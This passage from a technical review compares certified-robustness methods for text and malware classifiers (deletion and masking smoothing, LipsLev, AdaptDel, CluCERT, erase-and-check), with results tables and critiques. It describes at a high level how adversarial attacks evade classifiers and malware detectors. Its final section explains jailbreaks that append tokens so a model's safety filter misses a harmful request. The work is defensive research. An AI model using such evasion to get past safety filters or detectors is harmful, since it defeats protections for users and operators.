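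Liu and colleagues also proved that their certificate is tight, meaning that no larger one can follow from the vote shares alone. The exact worst case is easy to find because every subset of k points is equally likely. When the adversary changes the cloud, the probability of every shared subset changes by the same factor, so no shared subset is worse than another. In ordered text, however, repeated words can make this factor vary from copy to copy.

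In the same experiments, when an adversary could modify 30 points in each cloud, subsampling certified 69.7% of the test objects and Gaussian noise certified none. The reason is the same as for inserted words. Two points in these clouds can be up to 3.46 apart, so covering even one arbitrary change requires a Gaussian radius of that size. At the noise level used, σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.5.

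### Certifying edits without smoothing

All these certificates have a small chance of error because they estimate p_A from random copies. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, a method without this risk. It certifies robustness to edits of individual characters and runs the classifier only once. It works for convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text and add up the results.

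The method limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores. Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival. If the margin can change by at most G per edit, the prediction is safe for

⌊g(x)/G⌋

edits, using the rival that gives the smallest result. The number G is called a Lipschitz constant.

To calculate G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues find a constant for each layer of the network and multiply them. Levenshtein distance can't compare the outputs of the inner layers, which are sequences of vectors, so they use a related measure called ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. Like Levenshtein distance, ERP distance is the smallest total over all alignments of the two sequences, so a word that merely shifts adds nothing.

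Three kinds of layer contribute to G:

- The embedding layer contributes either the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- Each convolutional layer contributes the summed sizes of the parts of its filter, because a changed character passes under each part in turn.
- The final layer contributes the size of the difference between the two classes' weights.

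LipsLev works with embeddings, as Text-CRS does, and still covers every edit within its radius, so embeddings alone don't rule out an edit distance certificate. The certificate depends on a distance that tolerates shifts and a model that limits the effect of any new character. Text-CRS keeps its embeddings fixed, whereas LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training. One edit can then change the margin by at most 1, so a margin of 2.7 certifies two edits.

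The table shows results for news topics (AG News), film review sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and fake news detection. Each row uses the version of LipsLev that certified the most texts against one edit. The brute-force column gives the share of texts that stayed correctly classified under every possible single edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy without edits | Brute force, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
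|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

Brute force finds the exact answer, so comparing it with LipsLev shows how many robust texts LipsLev fails to certify. On AG News, 23% of the texts withstand any one edit but receive no certificate. On Fake-News, the difference is below one percentage point, although that test used only 50 texts. LipsLev takes about 0.01 seconds per AG News text, while brute force takes 29 seconds. Trying every combination of two edits took too long to finish.

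The limit on the scores also reduces ordinary accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, a network without the limit reached 87.2% accuracy but had a constant of 129, and the method could certify none of its predictions. With the limit, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and the method certified 7.2% of the texts against one edit.

The experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer. Extending LipsLev to Transformers such as BERT is difficult because their Lipschitz constants have no upper bound. Most Transformers also group characters into tokens, and nobody has worked out how much changing one character can alter that grouping. Smoothing avoids both problems because its proofs don't depend on the internal workings of the base classifier.

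## What has been measured

None of the Text-CRS, RS-Del, CERT-ED and AdaptDel experiments compares embedding noise with deletion under edit distance. Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of the CERT-ED experiments because they consider its edit distance certificates vacuous, and the AdaptDel experiments also omit it. Zhang and colleagues compared Text-CRS only with methods that certify substitutions. The measurements therefore mostly show how deletion compares with masking.

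Text-CRS and CERT-ED both report results on AG News and IMDB, but their certified accuracies are not directly comparable. With BERT, Text-CRS reached a certified accuracy of 90.8% for insertions on IMDB. That figure includes every correctly classified review with an embedding radius above zero, even if the radius is too small to reach any other word. CERT-ED's certified accuracy at a radius of one edit includes a review only if no single edit can change the prediction. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED classified 88.3% of the IMDB reviews correctly, and its certified accuracy for one or more edits can only be lower.

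The test conditions differ too. The CERT-ED experiments use whole test sets rather than samples of 500 texts, one classifier for all edits, fewer copies per text and a lower confidence level. A fair comparison would use the same texts and the same base model, and measure the share of texts that each method certifies against one edit, two edits and so on.

### Masking as the baseline

The baseline in the text experiments is RanMASK, a masking method that Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023. RanMASK adapts randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi developed for images. It hides a fixed share of the words and leaves the others in place, and the base classifier learns to classify the text from the words that remain.

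Suppose the mechanism keeps k of a text's m words, and the adversary substitutes r words. The masks hide all r substitutes with probability

C(m − r, k) / C(m, k).

Those copies look the same whether they come from the edited text or the original. Huang and colleagues explain in their review of the method for RS-Del that the top class therefore keeps at least p_A − 1 + C(m − r, k)/C(m, k) of the vote. In a two-class task, the certified radius is the largest r for which this bound is at least one half. No simple formula gives that r, but a computer can find it quickly because the bound only falls as r grows.

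For a 200-word review with a p_A of 0.98, masking 90% of the words gives a radius of 6, and so does deletion at the same rate. The two formulas hardly differ for long texts, so any gap between the methods in practice comes mainly from how well the base classifier classifies masked or shortened copies.

However, the guarantees cover different edits. Masking never changes the length of a text, so a review and the same review with one word inserted have no masked copies in common. RanMASK therefore certifies only substitutions, whatever its radius.

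### Accuracy and radius on five text datasets

Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on AG News, IMDB and three datasets that they consider more likely targets for attackers. Of these three, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews contain news articles, some of them unreliable or satirical. Their base classifier was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT and small by current standards. They trained it on masked texts for RanMASK and on shortened texts for CERT-ED, using the same settings for both.

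The table shows results on the full test sets with 90% of the words masked or deleted. The radius is measured in substitutions for masking and in edits of any kind for deletion.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 4 | 3 |
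| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 4 | 5 |

Deletion was more accurate than masking on the four datasets with longer texts, and its median radius was at least as large even though it covers more kinds of edits. Masking did better on AG News.

On SpamAssassin and LUN, the median radius of 6 is the largest that a 90% deletion rate allows. At least half the texts reached this maximum, so a better classifier could not have raised the median. On IMDB, the classifier limited the radius. In a two-class task, a radius of 2 at this rate corresponds to a p_A between about 0.69 and 0.77, so roughly a quarter of the shortened copies of a typical review got the wrong label. A film review's sentiment can depend on a few words, such as "not", which random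 deletion often removes, while signs of spam and unreliable news appear throughout a text.

A higher deletion rate increases the difference between tasks. The table shows CERT-ED's accuracy, followed by its median radius, at five of the seven rates Huang and colleagues tried.

| Dataset | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8%, 0 | 93.3%, 2 | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
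| IMDB | 94.3%, 0 | 89.6%, 1 | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.2%, 0 | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 99.3%, 0 | 98.9%, 3 | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews | 95.0%, 0 | 95.6%, 2 | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

For spam, raising the deletion rate from 80% to 95% more than tripled the median radius without reducing accuracy. For AG News, raising it from 90% to 95% lowered accuracy by four percentage points and left the median radius unchanged. At 99%, most copies of a 38-word news item contain no words, and the classifier did no better than guessing among the four topics. Masking failed similarly on IMDB at 95%, where its accuracy fell to exactly 50%.

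### Why masking does better on short texts

Huang and colleagues also split each test set into four groups by length. In the shortest quarter of AG News, where items average 27 words, masking classified 90.9% of the texts correctly and deletion 89.4%. In the longest quarter of IMDB, where reviews average 461 words, masking classified 81.9% correctly and deletion 87.3%.

They suggest that masking does better on short texts because it preserves the length and the positions of the remaining words. Another likely reason is that deletion keeps a random number of words. At a 90% rate, about 6% of the copies of a 27-word item are empty, whereas masking always leaves about three words visible.

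The many mask symbols in a long text may impair the base model's predictions. RoBERTa also accepts only about 500 tokens at once, and each mask symbol counts toward that limit. The end of a long review may therefore not fit after masking, while a review with 90% of its words deleted fits easily.

### Certified cardinality

A radius of 4 substitutions and a radius of 3 edits of any kind are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues therefore also count the texts inside each certified set and call the result the certified cardinality. For masking, with a vocabulary of V words, the count is exact:

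Σ C(m, i) · (V − 1)^i, summed from i = 0 to r.

Each term counts the ways to choose i positions and replace the word in each with one of the V − 1 other words, where V is 50,265, the size of RoBERTa's vocabulary. For edit distance, different edits can produce the same text, so the count used is a lower bound, typically about ten times too small.

For the seven-word film sentence at radius 1, the count under edit distance is a little more than twice the count under Hamming distance. At larger radii and in longer texts, the counts are so large that Huang and colleagues report them as powers of ten. At the 90% rate, the median count on SatNews was about 10^28 for masking and 10^35 for deletion. On AG News, masking had the higher median, 10^23 compared with 10^19 for deletion.

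A large difference in the size of certified sets can correspond to a small difference in radius. On IMDB, the median cardinality of CERT-ED's certified sets is about 10^7.5 when the median radius is 1, 10^14.5 when it is 2 and 10^21 when it is 3, so each additional edit multiplies the cardinality by roughly ten million. Huang and colleagues report that on SatNews, CERT-ED certifies sets up to 10^10 times larger than RanMASK's at the same accuracy, which amounts to one or two more edits.

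The count is also a poor guide to which attacks a certificate stops. Nearly all the texts in these sets are nonsense, because most words in the vocabulary make no sense at most positions. Allowing insertions also adds little to the count. At radius 6, the edit distance ball is only about 64 times as large as the Hamming ball, since each edit can be an insertion as well as a substitution. A masking certificate for seven substitutions would therefore contain far more texts than a deletion certificate for six edits, even though it does not cover the insertion of even one word.

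Text-CRS could score even better by this measure. As the previous section explained, a classifier that fully shuffles its input certifies every order of a text if it certifies the text at all. A text of 43 different words has about 6 × 10^52 orders, far more than the 10^19 texts in CERT-ED's median certificate on AG News, but none of those orders contains a new word. Cardinality is useful for comparing masking with deletion, where the certified sets have similar shapes, but a large certified set may not cover the whole edit distance ball.

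### Attacks on the text classifiers

A certificate gives a minimum level of robustness, so a classifier may also resist many attacks that go beyond the certified radius. To test this, Huang and colleagues ran five attacks directly against the smoothed classifiers. Besides CLARE, BAE-Insert and TextFooler, they used BERT-Attack, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, and DeepWordBug, which changes letters within words. The attacks had access to the classifier's confidence for each class.

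The attacks targeted 1,000 texts per dataset at the 90% rate. Each prediction used only 100 copies because an attack queries the classifier thousands of times. Any attack still running after ten minutes was stopped and counted as a failure. Robust accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The table shows AG News and IMDB, where deletion fell furthest behind masking against some of the attacks.

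| Dataset and classifier | CLARE | BAE-Insert | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, no smoothing | 29.5% | 58.5% | 29.0% | 22.1% | 43.5% |
| AG News, masking | 77.3% | 79.6% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 47.7% |
| AG News, deletion | 67.9% | 78.1% | 54.4% | 56.1% | 56.9% |
| IMDB, no smoothing | 50.3% | 28.1% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| IMDB, masking | 85.5% | 81.9% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 45.9% |
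| IMDB, deletion | 82.3% | 71.1% | 55.3% | 54.0% | 49.9% |

Smoothing with either deletion or masking helped a great deal. Deletion did worse than masking against the two attacks that insert words, but better against the three that only replace words or letters. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the certificates, since deletion certifies insertions and masking certifies only replacements.

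On the other three datasets, deletion again had higher robust accuracy against all three replacement attacks. Against CLARE and BAE-Insert, its robust accuracy was slightly lower on SpamAssassin and higher on LUN and SatNews. In total, deletion had the higher robust accuracy in 19 of 25 comparisons, although Huang and colleagues count 20.

They attribute the weak results to the time limit. The deletion classifier runs about three times as fast as the masking classifier, so an attacker can query it more often in ten minutes. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries against deletion and 4,253 against masking. On IMDB, most CLARE and BAE-Insert attacks on the masking classifier ran out of time. On SatNews, every CLARE attack on either classifier ran out of time, so the robust accuracies there are the same as the accuracies on unaltered texts and are no evidence of resistance.

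A later test supports this explanation. In the AdaptDel experiments, Huang and colleagues gave every attack the same limits of 3,000 queries and two hours. On IMDB, robust accuracy against CLARE was 67.5% for fixed-rate deletion and 68.0% for masking. Against BAE-Insert, it was 69.0% and 68.0%, respectively. With only 200 texts, differences of a few points mean little, but the earlier gap of nearly eleven points for BAE-Insert disappeared. They didn't repeat the test on AG News, where the gap for CLARE had been more than nine points.

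The second test also shows that the ten-minute limit had made both methods look more robust than they were. With more time, CLARE reduced their scores on IMDB to about 68%, from 82% and 86%.

This test included FreeLB, which trains a classifier on embeddings with small adversarial changes and offers no certificate. On IMDB, FreeLB scored higher than smoothing against CLARE (73.5%) and BAE-Insert (73.0%), but it scored only 10.0% against TextFooler and 6.0% against BERT-Attack, compared with 53.0% and 58.0% for fixed-rate deletion. AdaptDel scored about the same as fixed-rate deletion against most attacks, so its larger certificates did not make it noticeably harder to attack.

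### Transferred attacks

An attacker who can't query the smoothed classifier may instead attack an ordinary one, hoping the altered text fools both. When Huang and colleagues tried this with the same five attacks, deletion did better than masking in 18 of 25 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

Transferred attacks were much weaker than direct ones. On AG News, the deletion classifier correctly labeled 89.7% of the texts that TextFooler had used to fool the ordinary classifier. When TextFooler attacked the deletion classifier directly, its robust accuracy was 56.1%. The two percentages refer to different sets of texts, but sampling alone can't explain such a large gap.

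Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS only with attacks aimed at an ordinary classifier, so their average of 77.1% against BAE-Insert is more comparable to the transfer results for deletion, which were 86.7% on AG News and 82.8% on IMDB. The comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because Zhang and colleagues used different base models and their own adversarial texts, and counted an answer only if it came with a positive radius. A direct attack on Text-CRS would probably lower its score too.

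### Malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on Windows programs using MalConv, a neural network that classifies a file as malicious or harmless from its raw bytes. They used two datasets. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public archive with harmless programs from a freshly installed Windows computer. VTFeed is a sample of files that users submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

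| Dataset | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | None | None |
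| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

At a 99.5% deletion rate, RS-Del classified 91% of the Sleipnir2 files correctly and certified them against any combination of up to 128 byte edits. Checking every file within that distance individually would take more than 10^308 runs of the classifier. To show what 128 bytes can mean in practice, Huang and colleagues ran a published set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of VTFeed files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an adversary could avoid most of these rules with edits of that size.

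The median radii are at or just below the largest possible, so the votes across copies of a typical file were almost unanimous. At a 99.5% rate, a unanimous vote across 4,000 copies gives a radius of 137.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a classifier can recognize malware from one byte in 200 because the vote pools many different samples of the file, some signs of malware survive deletion (such as the file's size or how often each byte occurs), and others appear in several places. At a 99.5% deletion rate, each byte has a more than 99% chance of appearing in at least one of 1,000 copies. They add that the task may be easy on these datasets. Accuracy fell much more on VTFeed, by 12 points at a 99% rate, so the 91% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of malware detection. VTFeed's terms of use prevented them from using it on their computing cluster, and they tried only two rates on it.

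Deleting whole machine instructions instead of single bytes gave nearly the same accuracy and the same median radii, now counted in instructions. Using the unequal vote thresholds described earlier, with 5% for the malicious class, raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes, as intended, and lowered it for benign files from 137 to 10. The share of malware that the classifier missed barely changed, from 6.8% to 6.6%. Lowering the threshold to 1% added only four bytes to the median radius for malicious files.

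Huang and colleagues also compared RS-Del with randomized ablation when only substitutions were allowed. At equal deletion and masking rates, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius. For files this long, the two methods' formulas give almost identical radii, so the advantage must come from the base classifier. Training on masked files was slower and ended with a higher error, even after they adjusted the training to help the masked version.

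### Attacks on the malware detector

Real attacks on malware detectors often change far more than a few hundred bytes. Huang and colleagues tested five such attacks at a 97% deletion rate, where the certified radius is at most 22 bytes. Two of the attacks edit only a file's header, with one typically changing 17 bytes and the other 58. These two succeeded on fewer than 1% of files without smoothing and on no files with smoothing.

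The other three attacks make much larger changes. Disp moves pieces of code to a new part of the file, Slack fills unused space with bytes chosen to mislead the model, and GAMMA appends parts of harmless programs. The table gives the share of malicious files that each attack disguised as harmless. For Disp and Slack, the attacker had full access to the model.

| Attack | Typical change | Sleipnir2, no smoothing | Sleipnir2, deletion | VTFeed, no smoothing | VTFeed, deletion |
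|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 17 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack | 35 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| GAMMA | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100.0% |

Smoothing made the detector easier to fool in two of the six comparisons. Huang and colleagues think that the Slack and GAMMA attacks change so much that they obscure the signs of malware. Deletion keeps every byte with the same probability, so if an attacker adds two megabytes of harmless code to a small malicious program, the copies left after deletion are almost entirely harmless code. GAMMA files made for the unsmoothed detector also fooled the smoothed one nearly every time, but Disp and Slack files rarely did.

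### Results with adaptive deletion rates

AdaptDel deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. Huang and colleagues compared it with CERT-ED and RanMASK on IMDB, SpamAssassin, LUN and Yelp, whose reviews the classifier must sort into five ratings. The table shows accuracy and mean certified radius. CERT-ED uses a 90% deletion rate, and AdaptDel's rate is at least 90%. The paper's own results table mislabels two of the datasets, but the names can be corrected using matching figures elsewhere in the paper.

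| Dataset | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Accuracy, AdaptDel | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Radius, CERT-ED | Radius, AdaptDel | Radius, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

AdaptDel raised the mean radius by 14% to 32% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Median cardinality hardly changed, because a text of average length gets about the same deletion rate as before. The gains come from long texts. On Yelp and IMDB, they are concentrated in the longest quarter of reviews, and results for shorter reviews are mixed.

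AdaptDel+, which calibrates the deletion rate for each range of lengths, more than doubled the mean radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but barely raised it on Yelp. Huang and colleagues report that their two methods lower accuracy by 0 to 2%, but on LUN AdaptDel+ was 3.1 points less accurate than CERT-ED. It also did poorly on the shortest quarter of LUN articles, perhaps because the calibration is unstable.

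The abstract of the AdaptDel paper reports an improvement in median cardinality of up to 30 orders of magnitude. This gain, achieved by AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN, corresponds to about four or five more edits. Most of it comes from deleting more words rather than from adapting the rate to each text. CERT-ED achieves most of the same gain when its fixed deletion rate rises from 90% to 95%, as its own experiments show.

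| Method | SpamAssassin accuracy | SpamAssassin median cardinality | LUN accuracy | LUN median cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 97.8% | 10^38.7 | 98.2% | 10^37.7 |
| CERT-ED, 95% | 97.8% | 10^67.0 | 96.1% | 10^61.4 |
| AdaptDel, 95% minimum | 97.7% | 10^69.8 | 96.2% | 10^65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 10^72.7 | 95.1% | 10^66.9 |

Compared with CERT-ED at 95%, AdaptDel+ gains about six orders of magnitude, or a little less than one edit, and loses about one point of accuracy. The simpler AdaptDel gains three to four orders of magnitude and loses almost no accuracy.

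The effect of smoothing depends heavily on the task. On Yelp, RoBERTa without smoothing chose the right rating for 69.3% of the reviews, and every smoothing method lowered that by more than ten points. For more than half the reviews, no method gave a useful certificate. Telling a four-star review from a five-star one depends on small differences in wording, which are usually lost when the mechanism removes nine words in ten.

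### Computing costs

The table shows how many seconds Huang and colleagues needed per text on one A100 graphics processor, with 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate.

| Dataset | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| IMDB | 13.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| SpamAssassin | 13.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| LUN | 14.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

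Deletion is faster than masking because its inputs are shorter. AdaptDel also searches for the radius with the knapsack bounds, but this takes less than 5% of the total time. AdaptDel was slow only on SpamAssassin, and that result conflicts with a separate speed test on the same dataset, where it was 20% faster than CERT-ED.

Training with deletion takes less time per pass through the data but needs more passes. On IMDB, the published figures add up to about 2.2 hours of training for the ordinary classifier, 5.7 for RanMASK, 2.3 for CERT-ED and 1.2 for AdaptDel. AdaptDel+ took 2.8 hours, plus 12 hours for calibration.

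Malware files are much longer, so they take longer to certify. Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours to certify the roughly 13,900 Sleipnir2 test files at a 95% deletion rate, or about 17 seconds per file. Randomized ablation took 210 hours, and the ordinary detector classified the same files in five minutes.

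## What edit distance counts and what it leaves out

The comparisons so far are based on whether a certificate covers every text within a given number of edits. This test makes sense if each edit takes the adversary some effort. Huang and colleagues defend it for malware on those grounds in the RS-Del paper, arguing that many attacks make small local changes one after another, so the number of edits grows with the length of the attack. But the number of edits is only a rough measure of how much a text has changed, since a single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence and rearranging a few words can take many edits.

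### Reordered words

In a text of 43 different words, each swap of neighboring words has a displacement of 2, so an order radius of 38 allows an adversary 18 separate swaps under the Text-CRS insertion and deletion certificates. The reordering certificate allows 19 because it includes displacements equal to the radius.

Levenshtein distance has no swap operation, so turning "offers delights" into "delights offers" takes two edits, either two substitutions or a deletion and an insertion. A certified radius of 6 therefore guarantees that the prediction stays the same under any three swaps. It covers more only in special cases, such as five swapped pairs in a row, where the swaps can share edits.

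Moving one word a long way has the opposite effect. Moving the first of the 43 words to the end takes two edits but produces a total displacement of 84, which exceeds a radius of 38. If we use the stated order radius and ignore the extra protection of a full shuffle, each certified set therefore contains reorderings that the other lacks.

Deletion smoothing also withstands many more swaps than its radius covers. Swapping two neighboring words changes a copy only if both survive deletion, which happens in 1% of copies at a 90% deletion rate. After k separate swaps, at least 0.99^k of the copies are unchanged. In a two-class task with p_A = 0.98, the top class keeps its majority through 65 swaps, if the text is long enough to contain them. The published formulas can guarantee only three because they count each swap as two arbitrary edits.

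### Edits that change the meaning

The RS-Del paper gives a simple objection to certifying against every edit. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one substitution away from "He likes cat". If a sentiment classifier labels "He likes cat" positive with a certified radius of 1, it must also wrongly label "He hates cat" positive.

The same conflict limits the radius for longer texts. Suppose two texts have different correct labels and are d edits apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii must add up to less than d, no matter how good the model or proof is. Otherwise, some text between them would fall within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it two labels.

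A human reader would not call "He hates cat" positive, so it isn't an adversarial text. This supports restricting the adversary to synonyms or to words with close embeddings. A certificate for synonyms requires the prediction to stay the same only where the correct label probably does too.

Limiting substitutions to synonyms can also let a certificate cover many more changes. With lists of 250 synonyms and a p_A of 0.991, the Text-CRS substitution formula certifies a 50-word text even if an adversary replaces every word with any of its four closest synonyms. Deletion at a 90% rate can never certify more than six substitutions. But words with close embeddings don't always have similar meanings. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have close vectors because they appear in similar contexts.

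However, real attackers don't have to use synonyms. A spammer can add an odd word to get an email past the filter without much weakening the sales pitch. Malware authors need their program to run, and its bytes have no synonyms. A certificate that covers only synonym substitutions gives no guarantee against such attacks.

The objection about meaning is also weaker for these tasks. A few edits rarely turn a spam email into a legitimate one, whereas sentiment can depend on a single adjective, as Huang and colleagues note in the CERT-ED paper. The small certified radii on IMDB are consistent with this difference.

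The certificate is conservative because an edit distance ball contains many changes that no sensible attacker would make, including edits that stop a malicious program from running. In AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. It is a better surrogate for spam and malware than for film reviews.

### What counts as one edit

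The number of edits in a change depends on whether they are counted in characters or words. The table gives both counts for four changes to "this film offers delights".

| Change | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "delights" becomes "delight" | 1 | 1 |
| "delights" becomes "de lights" | 1 | 2 |
| "film" becomes "movie" | 5 | 1 |
| "truly" is added at the front | 6 | 1 |

One character edit equals at most two word edits, and it equals two only when it adds or removes a space between words. A radius of six word edits therefore covers any three character edits, or any six if none adds or removes a space. A radius of six character edits covers adding "truly" and a space, but not "extremely".

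Zhang and colleagues leave typing errors out of Text-CRS because spell checkers can correct them. A misspelled word is unlikely to be on a synonym list, so the substitution certificate usually does not cover it.

Many language models split words into fragments, which are a poor unit for measuring an attack. Changing one letter can change how a word is split and so alter several fragments.

For malware, replacing a five-byte instruction can take five byte edits but only one instruction edit.

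### Paraphrase

A paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing most of the words. "There is much to enjoy in this movie" means roughly the same as "this film offers delights", but the two are eight word edits apart, which is more than any certificate can cover at a 90% deletion rate.

Raising the deletion rate doesn't solve the problem for longer texts. If a paraphrase of a 200-word review takes 100 edits, covering it requires a rate above 99.3%, which leaves fewer than two words on average. Embedding noise does little better. Even with the smaller BERT distances and a unanimous vote, the Text-CRS insertion classifier covers only about 15 inserted words of typical length.

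Zhang and colleagues also exclude paraphrases, arguing that it is hard to rewrite a sentence without changing its meaning. That assumption was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now, when language models paraphrase easily.

### Smoothing for large language models

A large language model (LLM) produces text rather than choosing from fixed classes, so to apply smoothing, researchers first classify each response, for example by sentiment or by whether the model refused the request. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that certifying the whole process of generating text and following instructions is still challenging.

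CERT-ED's theorem holds for any base classifier, including an LLM that labels texts. But with the usual sample sizes, each text requires 5,000 calls to the model, and an LLM without special training would have to classify texts with 90% of their words missing.

### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, replace words with synonyms instead of removing them, so an LLM can classify the copies without retraining. The method has four steps:

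1. An LLM ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text. In each, it keeps s randomly chosen words and replaces the others with synonyms.
3. It groups the copies by meaning, using BERT embeddings, and discards all but the largest group.
4. The LLM classifies the remaining copies, and the program counts the votes.

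For a shortened text of n words, the certificate covers d substitutions if

p_A − p_B > 2γ · (1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)).

The fraction is the probability that none of the d altered words is among the s words that the program keeps. The factor γ is the largest probability that the prediction changes when the program keeps at least one altered word. Setting γ = 1 gives the usual condition for masking, and a smaller γ gives a larger radius.

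Wang and colleagues tested the method with ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, including SST-2 (film review sentences) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They compared it with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, which asks an LLM to fill in the masked words. All three methods worked on the shortened texts.

| Dataset | Average radius, RanMASK | Average radius, SelfDenoise | Average radius, CluCERT |
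|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

These radii count only substitutions, and they apply to the shortened text. If an adversary changes one word of the original, the LLM may rank the words differently and keep different ones, so one edit to the original could become several in the shortened text.

A more serious problem is the proof's assumption that two texts produce the same copy whenever the program replaces every word on which they differ. This would be true if the replacements depended only on the words left in place, but CluCERT replaces words with their synonyms. If an adversary changes "good" to "awful", the program will draw synonyms of "awful", and the copies will still differ.

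Wang and colleagues also approximate γ by p_A rather than calculating it. They assume that the model's prediction is roughly independent of whether a copy contains an altered word, but an adversary chooses words to break that assumption.

In GSM8K, changing one number in a word problem usually changes the correct answer. A model with a valid radius of 1 on such a problem would have to give the same answer for every other number, and nearly all of those answers would be wrong. The radii in the table are therefore better understood as estimates of robustness to replacing words with similar ones than as guarantees against arbitrary substitutions.

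CluCERT did make attacks less successful in practice. In tests on AG News with the open model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack, which makes small changes to words, succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT, 34.4% against SelfDenoise and 47.1% against RanMASK.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes tokens to protect against inserted text. It addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the model's safety filter no longer recognizes the request as harmful.

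In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) describe the version of the method for strings added at the end of a prompt. The program runs a filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with its last token erased, its last two erased, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these. If the adversary added at most d tokens, one of the checked prompts is the original request, so the method detects altered harmful requests at least as often as the filter detects unaltered ones. According to Pratap and colleagues, the original paper reports certified accuracies of 92% and 99% for two filters.

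This guarantee needs no random copies or majority vote. Protecting against 20 added tokens takes 21 checks, while deletion smoothing would need a deletion rate above 96.6% to certify 20 insertions. The rule resembles an extreme version of the unequal vote thresholds in RS-Del, because a single vote is enough to reject a prompt.

The method's repeated checks also increase false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs at each length, 21 checks could reject up to 21% of harmless prompts. The certificate covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that a harmless prompt will still pass after an edit.

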